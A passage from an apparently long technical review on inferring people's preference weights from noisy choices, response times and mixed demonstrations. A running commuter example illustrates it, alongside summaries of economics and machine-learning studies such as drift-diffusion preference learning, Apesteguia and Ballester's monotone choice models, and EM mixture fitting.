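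In the second list, the safer lottery pays 25 or 45 crowns and the riskier one pays 5 crowns or a sum that rises from 40 to 215. Someone who cares only about the average payoff makes five safe choices here, and random errors don't change her expected count. But most people are somewhat averse to risk. Someone for whom x crowns have a utility of x^0.7 would, without errors, make three safe choices in the first list and seven in the second. With errors, the expected counts are 3 + 2e and 7 − 2e, so the same error rate makes her look more risk-averse in the first list and less risk-averse in the second. In both lists, errors pull her count towards five, the average for someone who tosses a coin in every row.

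Andersson and colleagues therefore predicted that the correlation between ability and risk aversion would change sign between the two lists. They invited a random sample of Danish adults to an online experiment with real payments, and measured ability with a test of 20 visual puzzles. Dropping people who chose the same side in every row left 1,756 people for the first list and 1,142 for the second. The correlation was −0.073 with the first list and +0.114 with the second. Among the 905 people in both samples, it was −0.120 and +0.084. A person one standard deviation higher in ability made about 0.14 fewer safe choices in the first list and 0.14 to 0.2 more in the second. These correlations are small, but a real link between ability and risk aversion should have the same sign in both lists.

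They also fitted a model of the choices. When the model assumed the same amount of noise for everyone, people with higher ability seemed less averse to risk. When noise could vary with ability, that relation disappeared, and higher ability instead predicted fewer random choices. This second result depends on an assumed form of noise, although it held under several alternatives.

The distinction matters for policy. People who score low on ability tests are less likely to own shares. If this is because they dislike risk, there is little reason to interfere, but if they are making mistakes, clearer financial products might help. To separate the two, Andersson and colleagues recommend several lists that place the switch point in different rows, and a model that lets the amount of noise vary between people. A 2010 study by Sousa, which they mention, used six lists, three biased in each direction,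 and found no relation between ability and risk aversion.

### What choice frequencies cannot reveal

So far we have assumed that the noise has a known form and an unknown level. Economists have long known that without any assumption about the form of the noise, we cannot infer which option a person prefers from how often they choose each one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues restate this result and offer a way around it.

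Suppose the commuter's feelings about the two options vary from day to day. On 60 mornings out of 100 the taxi seems better by 1 unit, and on the other 40 the bus seems better by 3. She takes the taxi 60% of the time, yet on average the bus is better by 0.6 units. If the bus had seemed better by only 1 unit on those 40 mornings, she would have made the same choices, but on average the taxi would have been better by 0.2. The frequencies fit either preference. To choose between them, we have to make an assumption about the noise, usually that it is symmetric, meaning that the felt gap is as likely to be above its average by a given amount as below it by that amount.

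The assumption that noise is symmetric can fail even in ordinary models. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with a probability of 1 in 20. The person gets a utility of m^α from a sum m, and α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. She takes the lottery only when α is above 1, which is 40% of the time, so an analyst who assumes symmetric noise concludes that she prefers the sure payment. But her average utility is about 0.05 higher from the lottery, because its advantage over the sure payment can reach 2.31 when α is high, while its disadvantage never exceeds 0.83 when α is low.

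### The response-time condition

Decision times provide some of the missing information about how large the gap felt on each occasion. People decide faster when the gap between the options is larger, a regularity known as the chronometric function. In the first version of the commuter example, the bus feels much better than the taxi whenever she chooses it, so she should choose the bus quickly and the taxi slowly.

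Let p be the share of trips on which she takes the taxi. Let F(taxi)(t) be the fraction of her taxi decisions that she makes within t seconds, and define F(bus)(t) in the same way. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she must prefer the taxi, or at least be indifferent, if

F(bus)(t) ≤ (p ÷ (1 − p)) × F(taxi)(t) for every t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p turns this into a rule about counting. Of the decisions she makes within any given time limit, at least as many must be for the taxi as for the bus. If we treat the record of 19 taxis and one bus as a complete description of her behaviour, it satisfies this rule unless the bus decision was the fastest.

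An informal version of the proof goes as follows. If larger gaps always lead to faster decisions, the decisions made within t seconds are the ones where the felt gap was at least some size v. So if the taxi is ahead or level at every time limit, a gap of at least v in the taxi's favour is at least as common as one in the bus's favour, and this is true for every v. The average gap is

average gap = ∫ [P(taxi better by at least v) − P(bus better by at least v)] dv, for v from 0 to infinity

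Nothing inside the integral is negative, so the average can't be negative either. The argument requires that time falls as the gap grows, but it doesn't depend on the exact relation between them.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it proves nothing. Still, if the noise is symmetric, the true choice and time distributions always satisfy the condition for the preferred option, so a researcher who believes in the Boltzmann model loses nothing by using the condition. The result also depends on defining a preference as an average over the person's changing feelings. One could object that a commuter who favours the taxi on 60 mornings out of 100 prefers the taxi, however strongly she feels on the other 40.

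The condition also gives only the direction of a preference. It can show that the commuter's w is at least 2/3, but not whether it is 0.70 or 0.99. To compare the strength of preferences, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues again assume symmetric noise and use decision times. Under symmetry, the felt gap exceeds its average in exactly half of all decisions. If the commuter takes the taxi on a share p of trips, the decision time that corresponds to the average gap is therefore the time within which she makes a fraction 1/(2p) of her taxi decisions. If she takes the taxi on 19 of 20 trips, she makes about 53% of her taxi decisions within that time.

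Suppose we have such times for choices between each taxi and the bus. The hurried commuter's average gaps are 3 for the private taxi and 2 for the shared taxi, so she chooses the private taxi over the bus more quickly than she chooses the shared one. The careful commuter's gaps are 0.3 and 0.8, so she is quicker to choose the shared taxi. We can therefore infer which taxi each commuter prefers without seeing her choose between the two, even if the amount of noise differs between pairs.

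A later version of the paper, by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2020), adds an application to experimental data. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, reports that the method correctly predicted 81% of choices between snacks outside the data it had used. In their own tests on two sets of choices between gambles, it predicted 76% and 72% correctly. The best of the standard methods, which assume a formula for utility and a distribution for noise, reached 60% and 59%. The method's predictions are all for pairs outside the data, so they depend on the symmetry assumption and do not measure how many pairs the assumption-free condition would settle.

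Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's method did no better than the standard ones at predicting how often people would choose each option. Such predictions require the further assumption that noise has the same distribution for every pair. The method also needs data with many repetitions of the same choice and reliable timing, which few ordinary records contain.

### Response times in recent preference learning

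Machine-learning research in 2025 and 2026 mostly uses a more specific model of timing, the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options and chooses when the evidence reaches one of two boundaries. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that ignoring response times reduces this to the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options.

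In the drift-diffusion model, the choice precision β depends on how much evidence a person waits for before choosing. If the boundaries are a distance a from the starting point and the evidence has one unit of noise per second, β equals 2a. The average decision time is (a ÷ gap) × tanh(a × gap), where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows from zero. For the hurried commuter, a is 0.5 and the gap is 3, which gives 0.15 seconds. For the careful one, a is 5 and the gap is 0.3, which gives 15 seconds. Their choices between taxi and bus were indistinguishable, but their average decision times differ by a factor of 100.

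This solution in turn assumes that both people accumulate evidence with the same amount of noise. If we divide the hurried commuter's gap, boundary and noise all by ten, we get a person with a gap of 0.3, and hence w = 0.7, who makes exactly the same choices at the same speed. Decision times therefore measure the gap only relative to the noise in a person's evidence, so comparing two people requires an assumption about that noise.

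Within the model, response times can greatly improve the estimate. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) proves that, when preferences are linear, an estimate from choices and response times converges at a rate of 1/n for n observations. It also notes that many experiments already have these data, because software time-stamps each answer.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) tests the idea on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a reward of 10 after a delay of one day to one year. The aim was to recover the participants' average preference from a random sample of choices, without knowing who had made each one. The paper concludes that response times contain information that is missing from choices alone, even though the drift-diffusion model only approximates how people decide. But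 the researchers computed the target average by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. The test therefore shows how closely anonymous choices with response times can reproduce the results of a person-by-person analysis, but it can't show whether that analysis got the preferences right.

Two other papers use timing more loosely. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference when training reward models, the part of RLHF that predicts human judgements. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) deals with decisions over several criteria, so it comes closest to inferring a preference vector. It models the probability of each observed response time as well as the usual probability of the choice, assuming that people take longer over options that are harder to tell apart. It also treats the times of different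 comparisons as independent. This assumption would fail if a person sped up with practice, and her preferences would seem to grow stronger over the session. Reading speed and distraction could distort the inferred preferences in a similar way, especially in RLHF, where the answers being compared can differ greatly in length.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Even with a correct noise model, an algorithm needs enough data. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, analyse how much it needs when a person compares pairs of trajectories that differ on d objectives. They want to recover the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that one cannot improve on any objective without doing worse on another. Their main theorem puts the sufficient number of comparisons in proportion to

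d × log(1/δ) ÷ ε²

where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the probability of missing it. Twice as many objectives require twice as many comparisons, and half the error requires four times as many. Greater confidence is cheap by comparison, since lowering δ from 5% to 1% adds only 54%. They also state a lower bound proportional to d ÷ ε², which would mean that no algorithm can do much better. The argument for it assumes that comparisons are drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to a program that chooses its own questions.

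The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The person's choices follow the Boltzmann model, and the choice precision is given.
- The differences between trajectories are bounded, so no comparison involves an arbitrarily large gap.
- The differences point in enough directions to span all d objectives.

The last of these excludes the 19-in-20 problem. The taxi and the bus differ by (3, −6), so choices between them give information only along that direction, however many there are. The two taxis differ by (1, −4). Adding this pair covers both dimensions, which is why the pair could separate the hurried commuter from the careful one. The proof also needs every trajectory's scores on the objectives, because it fits the weights to differences between those scores. Yet Cherukuri and Lala describe the rewards behind the scores as hidden and as part of what the algorithm must learn.

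The proof doesn't establish the stated rate of 1/ε² either. It first shows that the error in the fitted loss is at most ε′ if the number of comparisons is proportional to 1/ε′². It then shows that the error in the weights is at most proportional to the square root of ε′. Getting the weights to within ε therefore requires ε′ to be about ε², so the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the error would then take sixteen times as much data instead of four. The stated rate is still plausible, because standard theory for this kind of regression gives it in large samples, and a hundred times as many trips reduced the error in the commuter's estimate tenfold, which matches that rate.

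When planning a study, the constant in front of the formula can matter more than the rate. Suppose the true value of w is 0.7 and we want to estimate it to within about 0.005 from choices between taxi and bus. We need about 100 trips if β is 8, about 2,000 if β is 1, and almost 200,000 if β is 0.1.

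## How do extreme preferences, and small departures from them, show in behaviour?

Someone who cares about a single objective behaves very consistently, but her weights are often harder to infer than those of someone who keeps changing her mind. This is because of where each person's weights lie relative to two kinds of boundary.

One is an edge of the weight range, where a single objective gets all the weight (w = 0 or w = 1 for the commuter). The other is a border between policy regions, such as w = 4/11 or w = 2/3.

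### Why extreme preferences look moderate

If a commuter makes no errors, her taxi rides fit every weight from 2/3 to 1, which is why DWPI would put her at the midpoint, 0.83. Bayes' rule gives the same average if the algorithm starts with a uniform prior, treating all weights from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The first taxi ride leaves the posterior uniform between 2/3 and 1, with a mean of 0.83, and further rides don't change it. So if the commuter's true weight is 1, the algorithm will make her look more moderate than she is, however many rides it observes.

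A different prior can reduce this pull. If we think 20% of commuters care only about speed, we can put a probability of 20% on w = 1 exactly and spread the rest evenly over the other values. The first taxi ride raises that probability to 43% and the mean of w to 0.90. But later rides still have no effect, so the estimate depends on how common we assumed such commuters to be.

Measurement error also pulls extreme estimates inward. Suppose a method measures w with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average for a commuter at 0.5, but not for a commuter at 1, because no weight can be above 1. If the algorithm replaces any result above 1 with 1, only the underestimates remain.

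| True weight | Average clipped estimate | Share of estimates at exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.1% |

Clipping is still worth doing for an individual because it reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.10 to 0.07 when the true weight is 1. The bias matters more when we average over many people, since a group of single-minded commuters will appear to care a little about cheapness.

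The last column shows the opposite mistake. If true weights of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 are equally common, only 52% of the estimates at exactly 1 come from people whose true weight is 1.

With more objectives, several weights can be estimated as zero at once. *Statistical inference for boundary constrained parameters* (2026) studies estimates in which some parameters cannot be negative, and proves that the possible data divide into separate regions, each with a different set of constrained parameters estimated as positive and the rest as exactly zero. Adding objectives also moves the average estimate of an extreme preference further from the extreme. Suppose someone puts all her weight on one of five objectives, and we measure each weight with an independent error of 0.1, replace negative results with 0 and rescale the weights to sum to 1. The estimate of her main weight then averages about 0.87,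 compared with 0.96 for two objectives.

Giving an objective exactly zero weight can matter more in practice than giving it slightly too much. If the taxi firm offers a discount, the same ride might score (10, 3) instead of (10, 0). A machine that uses w = 1 is indifferent between the full fare and the discount, because it gives cheapness no weight. A machine that uses w = 0.96 always takes the discount. Similarly, a household robot that gives safety zero weight has no reason to steer around a vase, even if the detour takes no extra time. Unless we are sure that a person is completely indifferent to an objective, it is safer to leave a little weight on it.

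### What reveals a small departure

If we know β, we can use a commuter's mistakes to estimate how far her preferences are from the extreme, w = 1. With β = 1, about a dozen trips are enough to tell w = 1 from w = 0.7 with at most a 5% chance of error either way. But it takes roughly 1,000 trips to tell w = 1 from w = 0.95, because she takes the taxi on 95% of days in one case and 93% in the other.

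Offering her the shared taxi (option D) can help estimate w even if she never errs, because it splits the remaining range at w = 0.8. The posterior mean rises from 0.83 to 0.9 if she still takes the private taxi and falls to 0.73 if she shares.

To split the range closer to 1, we need stranger options. An option that ties with the private taxi at w = 0.95 must offer 19 units of cheapness for every unit of speed it gives up. A bus with scores of (9.5, 9.5) would do, but it would have to be almost as fast as a taxi and almost free. To tie at w = 0.99, an option with equal scores would need (9.9, 9.9).

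A slight concern for a second objective therefore affects choices only when serving it means giving up very little of the first. Everyday records contain few such choices, so they are poor evidence for distinguishing someone who cares slightly about price from someone who doesn't care about it at all. A researcher can ask people about a hypothetical bus, but then has to trust that they would act as they say.

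### Inconsistent behaviour at an inner border

Near a border, an error of 0.01 in an inferred weight can lead to the wrong prediction for every trip, as with the commuters at 0.66 and 0.67. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Demonstration-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use such borders to train agents from demonstrations whose weights are unknown. Their algorithm uses the demonstrations to compute the corner weights, where the best policy changes, and trains the agent at the corner weight where it can improve most. This works for training, but a corner weight doesn't identify the demonstrator's preference, because two different demonstrations can be equally good there.

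People near a border can also seem inconsistent even when their preferences hardly change. Suppose the commuter's weight varies from day to day around an average of 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If she makes no other errors, she takes the taxi on 57% of days and the bus on the rest. With the same variation around 0.9, she would take the taxi every day and seem much more decided, although her preferences would be no more stable.

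Choosing more carefully (a higher β) doesn't make the first commuter's record look more consistent. Under the Boltzmann model, at exactly w = 2/3 and β = 1, she takes the taxi on 49% of days, takes the bus on 49% and walks on 2%. At β = 10 she almost never walks but still splits her trips evenly between taxi and bus. Both have the same utility, so neither choice is a mistake, though an observer might call the pattern erratic.

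If the noise model and β are correct, this seemingly erratic record gives a better estimate of the weight w than a consistent one. With β = 1, an estimate of w from 100 choices between taxi and bus is typically off by 0.02 at the border and by 0.05 at w = 1. With β = 10, the error at the border falls to 0.002, but at w = 1 the commuter almost never takes the bus, so we can learn little from her choices about how far above the border she is.

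An even split has other explanations, though. Someone who tosses a coin between taxi and bus produces the same record whatever her weight, and two people who share an account could produce it too. Adding walking as an option helps identify random choice, since a person who picks at random among the three would walk on a third of days, while the commuter at the border with β = 1 walks on only 2%.

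### Telling similar agents apart

*MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows how inference gets harder as preferences become less extreme. The researchers simulated households in which one of two agents has changed something, such as turning on the laundry machine, and had a model infer which agent did it. The model receives both agents' movements step by step, so the researchers can measure how much evidence it needs before it rates the right agent as more likely.

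In most of their tests, each agent has only one activity. In this experiment, either agent can feed the dog or do the laundry. The researchers set each agent's preference for its own activity to 1.0, 0.8 or 0.6 and gave the rest to the other agent's activity. Before each run, the program picks an activity at random with these probabilities, then plans the shortest route to each step, so the agents don't wander or make careless mistakes.

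The models learn from records of each agent's past behaviour. They then simulate many continuations of the current run and count how often each agent reaches the state in question. One model uses only visual evidence, while the other also uses the sound of the agent's next action.

With preferences of 1.0, both models reached an accuracy of 0.6 after seeing about 40% of the run. With preferences of 0.6, the model with sound needed 70% of the run and the vision-only model needed 85%. An accuracy of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance, since guessing between two agents gives 0.5. Jin and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 in their main comparison.

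These models identify agents rather than estimate preference vectors. Here, a preference of 0.6 also means something different from a weight of 0.6. An agent with that preference feeds the dog in some runs and does the laundry in others, whereas a commuter with w = 0.6 takes the same compromise, the bus, every day.

Suppose we see only which activity an agent chooses in each run, and we want odds of 19 to 1 on which of the two agents it is. At a preference of 1.0, one run is enough. At 0.8 we need about five runs on average, and at 0.6 about 37. So a moderate departure from an extreme preference, to 0.8, still leaves the agents easy to tell apart if we can watch several complete runs.

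### When stronger preferences look weaker

In the commuter example, a stronger preference for speed makes taxi rides more frequent. Standard noise models do not guarantee that every kind of preference will show in behaviour this way. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) show that, beyond some level of risk aversion, these models predict that more risk-averse people will gamble more often.

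They consider a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise. A person gets the following utility from a sum m:

utility = m^(1 − ω) ÷ (1 − ω), or ln m when ω = 1

Here ω measures risk aversion. At ω = 0, only the average payoff matters, and higher values mean stronger aversion. For each person, we can calculate the guaranteed amount that is worth as much as the gamble, and how often they would choose the gamble over the $5 under the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

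| Risk aversion ω | Sure sum worth as much as the gamble | Predicted share of gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% |
| 0.19 | about $5 | about 50% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 44% |

The model's predictions are sensible up to ω = 0.75, but then the predicted share of gambles starts to rise. Someone with ω = 5 would swap the gamble for $1.03, yet the model predicts that 44% of the time she will choose the gamble over $5.

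This happens because the utility formula flattens as ω grows. At ω = 5, the utilities of $1 and $5 differ by only 0.25, and those of $5 and $60 by less than 0.001. When utilities differ this little, the Boltzmann model predicts a choice close to a coin toss.

This causes two problems when we infer ω from behaviour. First, the same behaviour can fit two very different values of ω. Someone who gambles a third of the time could have an ω of 0.32 or 2. Second, the model can detect only a limited degree of risk aversion. With β fixed at 1, no value of ω brings the probability of gambling below 22%, so the best estimate of ω for a person who never gambles is 0.75, however strongly she dislikes risk.

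Apesteguia and Ballester prove that such a turning point exists for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for everyone. The result holds for the two most common utility formulas and for many forms of noise besides the Boltzmann model. With the formula above, multiplying all the payoffs by a large number makes the problem worse, because it moves the turning point down towards the value at which a person is indifferent between the gambles.

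Apesteguia and Ballester also give a condition for when the problem does not arise. The probability of choosing an option moves in one direction as a preference parameter rises only if the utility gap between the options does too. The commuter's gap between taxi and bus is 9w − 6, which rises all the way to w = 1, so a weighted sum with a fixed β meets this condition. But they advise caution with parameters that enter utility non-linearly, such as one that measures how well two goods complement each other. Researchers who replace the weighted sum with a more flexible formula should check that the gap still moves in one direction.

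They solve this by adding noise to the preference instead of to the utilities. In this random parameter model, a person's ω varies from one choice to the next, and each time she takes the option that is best for her current value. The share of gambles then always falls as her average ω rises. With roughly as much variation as they estimate from real choices, the share in this example is 20% at ω = 0.75 and 1% at ω = 2. With this noise alone, a person would never choose an option that is worse at every value of ω, but real people sometimes do. The model therefore also includes a small probability that she makes the opposite choice from the one she intended.

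The choice of model made a large difference to the estimates from an earlier experiment with 253 Danish adults. For the whole group, the estimate of ω was 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with the random parameter model. For the 20% who had made the fewest risky choices, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

The standard model reached 1.46 only because its noise estimate changed too, with choice precision rising from 0.275 for the whole group to about 129 for the most cautious fifth. When Apesteguia and Ballester kept each model's precision at its whole-group value, the standard model gave the most cautious fifth an ω of 0.71, barely above the whole group's 0.66, while the random parameter model gave 1.92. An algorithm that uses one β for everybody could therefore almost completely miss how strongly the most cautious people dislike risk.

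Nobody knows these participants' true risk aversion, so the data can't show directly which model is right. But the gap between the models grows among more cautious people, as the theory predicts, and it is hard to defend a model in which greater risk aversion leads to more gambling.

### Why unsure people choose less extremely

People may also act less extremely than their preferences justify because they are unsure which choice is best. Enke and Graeber (2023) study this in *Cognitive Uncertainty* by asking people how confident they are in their decisions.

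In one of their experiments, 500 people said how much guaranteed money various lotteries were worth to them. Each lottery paid between $15 and $25 with a probability from 1% to 99%, and otherwise nothing. After each answer, participants said how certain they were that the lottery's true value to them lay within 50 cents of their answer. They expressed some doubt about 83% of their answers. People who expressed more doubt also gave more variable answers when they saw the same lottery again, although the correlation was modest (0.27).

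Enke and Graeber model an unsure person's average answer as a compromise:

average answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default answer

The default is what the person would say without thinking, and it is assumed to lie somewhere in the middle of the range. The harder the person finds the problem, the lower λ is.

The data fit this pattern. As uncertainty rose from 0% to 50%, the effect of the winning probability on people's valuations fell by almost half, from 0.73 to about 0.40 percentage points of the prize for each percentage point of probability. For a $20 prize, their fitted line gives the following average valuations:

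| Chance of winning $20 | Average payoff | Valuation with no uncertainty | Valuation with 50% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 | $5.40 | $7.20 |
| 90% | $18 | $17.10 | $13.60 |

People who are unsure how much a lottery is worth to them seem to like risk when the odds are poor and dislike it when the odds are good. An algorithm that treated their valuations as exact could infer opposite attitudes to risk from the same person, depending on which lotteries were in its data. When people reported no uncertainty, the median valuation showed almost no such distortion.

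A correlation with stated confidence could have other causes, so Enke and Graeber also made the problem harder for randomly chosen participants. They replaced simple percentages with expressions such as (7 × 6 ÷ 2 − 11)%. People became less certain, and their answers moved further towards the middle. This is better evidence that difficulty causes the effect, because the arithmetic changes neither the lottery nor anyone's taste for risk.

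*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) presents models which predict that people will overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Like the errors from clipping, these errors shift estimates away from both ends of the scale, but they arise in the person's own judgement, so improving the measurement would not remove them.

Enke and Graeber's experiments concern lotteries and forecasts, so applying their model to preference weights is an extrapolation. Suppose a commuter has w = 1, her default answer is 0.5, and λ is 0.5. If we ask her how much speed matters to her, she will say 0.75 on average. A machine that takes this answer as her true weight will book the shared taxi, which gives her 1 unit less utility than the private taxi.

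The same average could also arise if she gave her real weight half the time and a random answer the rest. Enke and Graeber accept both interpretations, because both give the same formula for the average. We could try to tell them apart by asking her repeatedly. Answers that cluster around 0.75 would suggest a steady pull, while many answers near 1 with the others scattered would suggest random choice. In the second case, her most common answer would be a better guide to her preference than her average.

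A pull towards the middle of the possible answers can make the inferred preference more extreme. Enke and Graeber use this pull in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* to explain why people often seem very impatient. Suppose someone's true preference is to value money 4% less for each year she has to wait. She should then value $100 in a month at $99.70 today and $100 in ten years at $66.50. If her default answer is $80 and λ is 0.7, she will say $93.80 and $70.50 instead. The first answer makes her look extremely impatient, because it implies that she discounts money by 54% a year, while the second implies 3.4%.

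Enke and Graeber also find that people who worry about making mistakes are twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This suggests that at least some of their apparent impatience comes from doubt about the right answer, and that an algorithm should not treat all of it as a preference to satisfy.

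## What is inferred when demonstrations mix several preferences?

So far each commuter has had one preference vector, even if she made mistakes or wavered around it, but some records reflect several vectors. Two commuters may share an account. One commuter's aims may change over time, for example if she is in a hurry during term and short of money in the summer. Or she may pursue two aims within a single journey, walking the first half to save money and then taking a taxi because she is late.

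A journey that serves a different aim in each half differs from an ordinary compromise. A commuter with w = 0.5 serves both aims at once by taking the bus, which scores (7, 6). If walking half the way and riding the other half earns half of each option's scores, that journey scores (5, 5), which is worse than the bus on both objectives. No preference vector makes it the best choice, so an algorithm given only the total has to treat it as a mistake. To learn the commuter's aims, the algorithm would have to infer weights for each half separately.

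### An average that fits nobody

Suppose a record contains equal numbers of taxi rides (A) and walks (C), and no bus rides (B). The taxi rides come from w = 1 and the walks from w = 0. If we fit a single w with β = 1, the average log-probability of a trip is

½ × 10w + ½ × (10 − 10w) − ln Z = 5 − ln Z, where Z = exp(10w) + exp(6 + w) + exp(10 − 10w)

Because w cancels out of the first part, the best w is the one that makes Z smallest. Setting the slope of Z to zero gives

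10 exp(10w) + exp(6 + w) = 10 exp(10 − 10w)

which holds at about w = 0.48. There the three exponentials are about 122, 652 and 181, so the model predicts a taxi 13% of the time, a bus 68% and a walk 19%. The best-fitting commuter takes the bus on two days out of three, although the record contains no bus rides.

If we also fit β, it falls to 0. Raising β above 0 improves the fit only if the chosen options have higher average utility than the three available options. Here the chosen options average 5 whatever w is, while the three options average (16 + w) ÷ 3, which is at least 5.33. So under any single preference vector, the recorded choices have lower average utility than random choices would. The typical probability of each recorded trip is 16% with β = 1 and 33% with β = 0. The fitted model therefore describes the choices as random, even though nobody made a mistake.

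Neither commuter has the average preference of 0.5. If a machine books the bus for both, one gets a utility of 7 and the other gets 6, when each could have had 10. But the average is useful if one option has to serve everybody, such as a travel pass that an employer buys for all staff. The bus gives the two commuters 6.5 on average, while the taxi and walking each give 5. Since utility is a weighted sum, the option that scores highest under the average weights always has the highest average utility, provided that utilities can be compared between people.

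A collapse in β is a sign that one vector may not be enough, but it is easy to miss. In this example, β falls to 0 only when taxis make up between 47% and 57% of trips. With 90% taxis and 10% walks, the best fit is w = 1 and β = 0.35. This fit looks like an ordinary careless commuter who likes speed, but it predicts a bus ride on 26% of days even though the commuter never took the bus.

If the record is half taxis and half buses, the fit does not show whether it mixes preferences. A single commuter on the border between preferring taxis and preferring buses (w = 2/3) fits the record almost perfectly with any high β, and so do two error-free commuters with weights of 0.9 and 0.4.

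### Telling a mixture from one noisy person

Under the Boltzmann model, the shares of the three options for any single commuter obey

(bus share)² ÷ (taxi share × walking share) = exp(2β(1 + w))

The right-hand side is never below 1. A long record with 40% taxis, 20% buses and 40% walks gives 0.25 on the left-hand side, so no single w and β can explain it. A short record can be enough evidence against a single w and β if it contains no bus trips, because even someone who picks at random has only a 2% chance of avoiding the bus for ten trips.

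Failing this test rules out a single Boltzmann-rational commuter who chooses among all three options, but it doesn't show that there are two commuters. A single commuter with w = 0.5 and no bus on her route is indifferent between the taxi and walking, so she also produces the even split.

When the shares pass the test, as with half taxis and half buses, we need other evidence, such as choices made when the options change. During a bus strike, the commuter at the border almost always takes the taxi, because it is worth 6.67 to her and walking is worth 3.33. Of the two commuters at 0.9 and 0.4, one takes the taxi and the other walks. Economists routinely use such changes. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) notes that standard methods for inferring a distribution of preferences use choices from several overlapping sets of options. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) recovers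 a person's ranking of three options from how the odds between two of them shift when the third becomes available.

Knowing which choices came from the same person also helps distinguish a mix of preferences from a single one. If each demonstration is one person's five trips in a week, the commuters at 0.9 and 0.4 produce weeks that are all taxis or all buses. A single commuter at the border, who is equally likely to take either on each trip, produces such a week only one time in 16.

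The order of trips can reveal a change of aims in the same way. A run of taxis followed by a run of walks over ten trips suggests that something changed, since ten independent coin tosses switch sides at most once only 2% of the time. But if the record is an unordered set of single choices from the same options, we know only how often each option was chosen, and more data will not distinguish the two commuters from the one at the border.

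### Sorting demonstrations into clusters

The usual remedy for pooled demonstrations is a mixture model. It assumes that there are K types of demonstrator, each with its own preference vector and its own share of the demonstrations. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, fit such a model with a standard algorithm called expectation–maximisation (EM). It starts from a guess at each type's vector and share, then alternates between two steps:

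1. For each demonstration, calculate the probability that it came from each type, known as the type's responsibility. For type k this is (share of k × probability of the demonstration under k's vector) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all types).
2. Set each type's share to its average responsibility. Then refit its preference vector, counting each demonstration in proportion to the type's responsibility for it.

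Suppose we fit two types (K = 2) to the record of taxis and walks, with β = 1, equal shares, and starting guesses of 0.6 and 0.4 for their vectors. The type at 0.6 gets 87% of the responsibility for each taxi ride and 11% for each walk. Refitting moves the vectors to about 0.80 and 0.25, and they reach 1 and 0 after a few more rounds. If both types had started at 0.5, every responsibility would have been one half, and the algorithm would never have separated them.

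Someone has to choose K, the number of types, in advance. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong K can force different behaviours into one distorted reward function or split one behaviour into redundant clusters. Fit alone can't show which K is right, because a model with more types can always fit at least as well.

Their own method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), also infers which states are forbidden to everybody. They tested it on a grid with two simulated experts, one who prefers to cross grass and one who prefers rocks. Neither can enter water. They drew ten trajectories from each expert, shuffled them and removed the labels. They knew the true weights because they had set them.

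In the example shown, MOCI recovered each expert's liking for one terrain and dislike of the others, but the paper reports no numerical error for the weights. Its main result, a mean squared error of 0.027 against 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods, measures how well MOCI found the forbidden squares.

Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with one cluster instead of two, over 50 random sets of demonstrations. The average log-likelihood per trajectory was −203.732 with one cluster and −203.699 with two. They call the improvement statistically significant, but it is tiny. If each set contained 20 trajectories, as in the main experiment, the difference adds up to 0.66, which makes the data about twice as probable with two clusters as with one. Standard criteria for choosing the number of clusters would require a much larger improvement to justify four more weights. MOCI also inferred the forbidden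 squares almost as accurately with one cluster as with two, with errors of 0.027 and 0.023.

This may be partly because MOCI treats any square that no expert visited as possibly forbidden, which led it to wrongly mark some harmless squares as forbidden. In the commuter example, it could conclude from the absence of bus rides that there is no bus. One indifferent commuter would then fit the record just as well as two commuters with opposite tastes.

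### Aims that change over time

When one person's aims change, we can let the preference vector change too. A switching model has a few fixed vectors and a probability of switching from one to another between trips. In a drifting model, the vector can change slightly from each trip to the next. Both models use the order of the trips, unlike a mixture model.

A simpler method is to give old choices less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then*, by Son, Bankes and colleagues, does this for language models, with a single parameter that discounts older comparisons exponentially. Faster discounting adapts sooner to a change of preference but makes the estimate less precise. If each trip counts for 0.9 times as much as the next one, the estimate is about as precise as one from 19 equally weighted trips, and after a sudden change of preference it takes seven trips for the new choices to outweigh the old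 ones. With a factor of 0.98, the estimate is about as precise as one from 99 trips, but the new choices take about 34 trips to outweigh the old ones.

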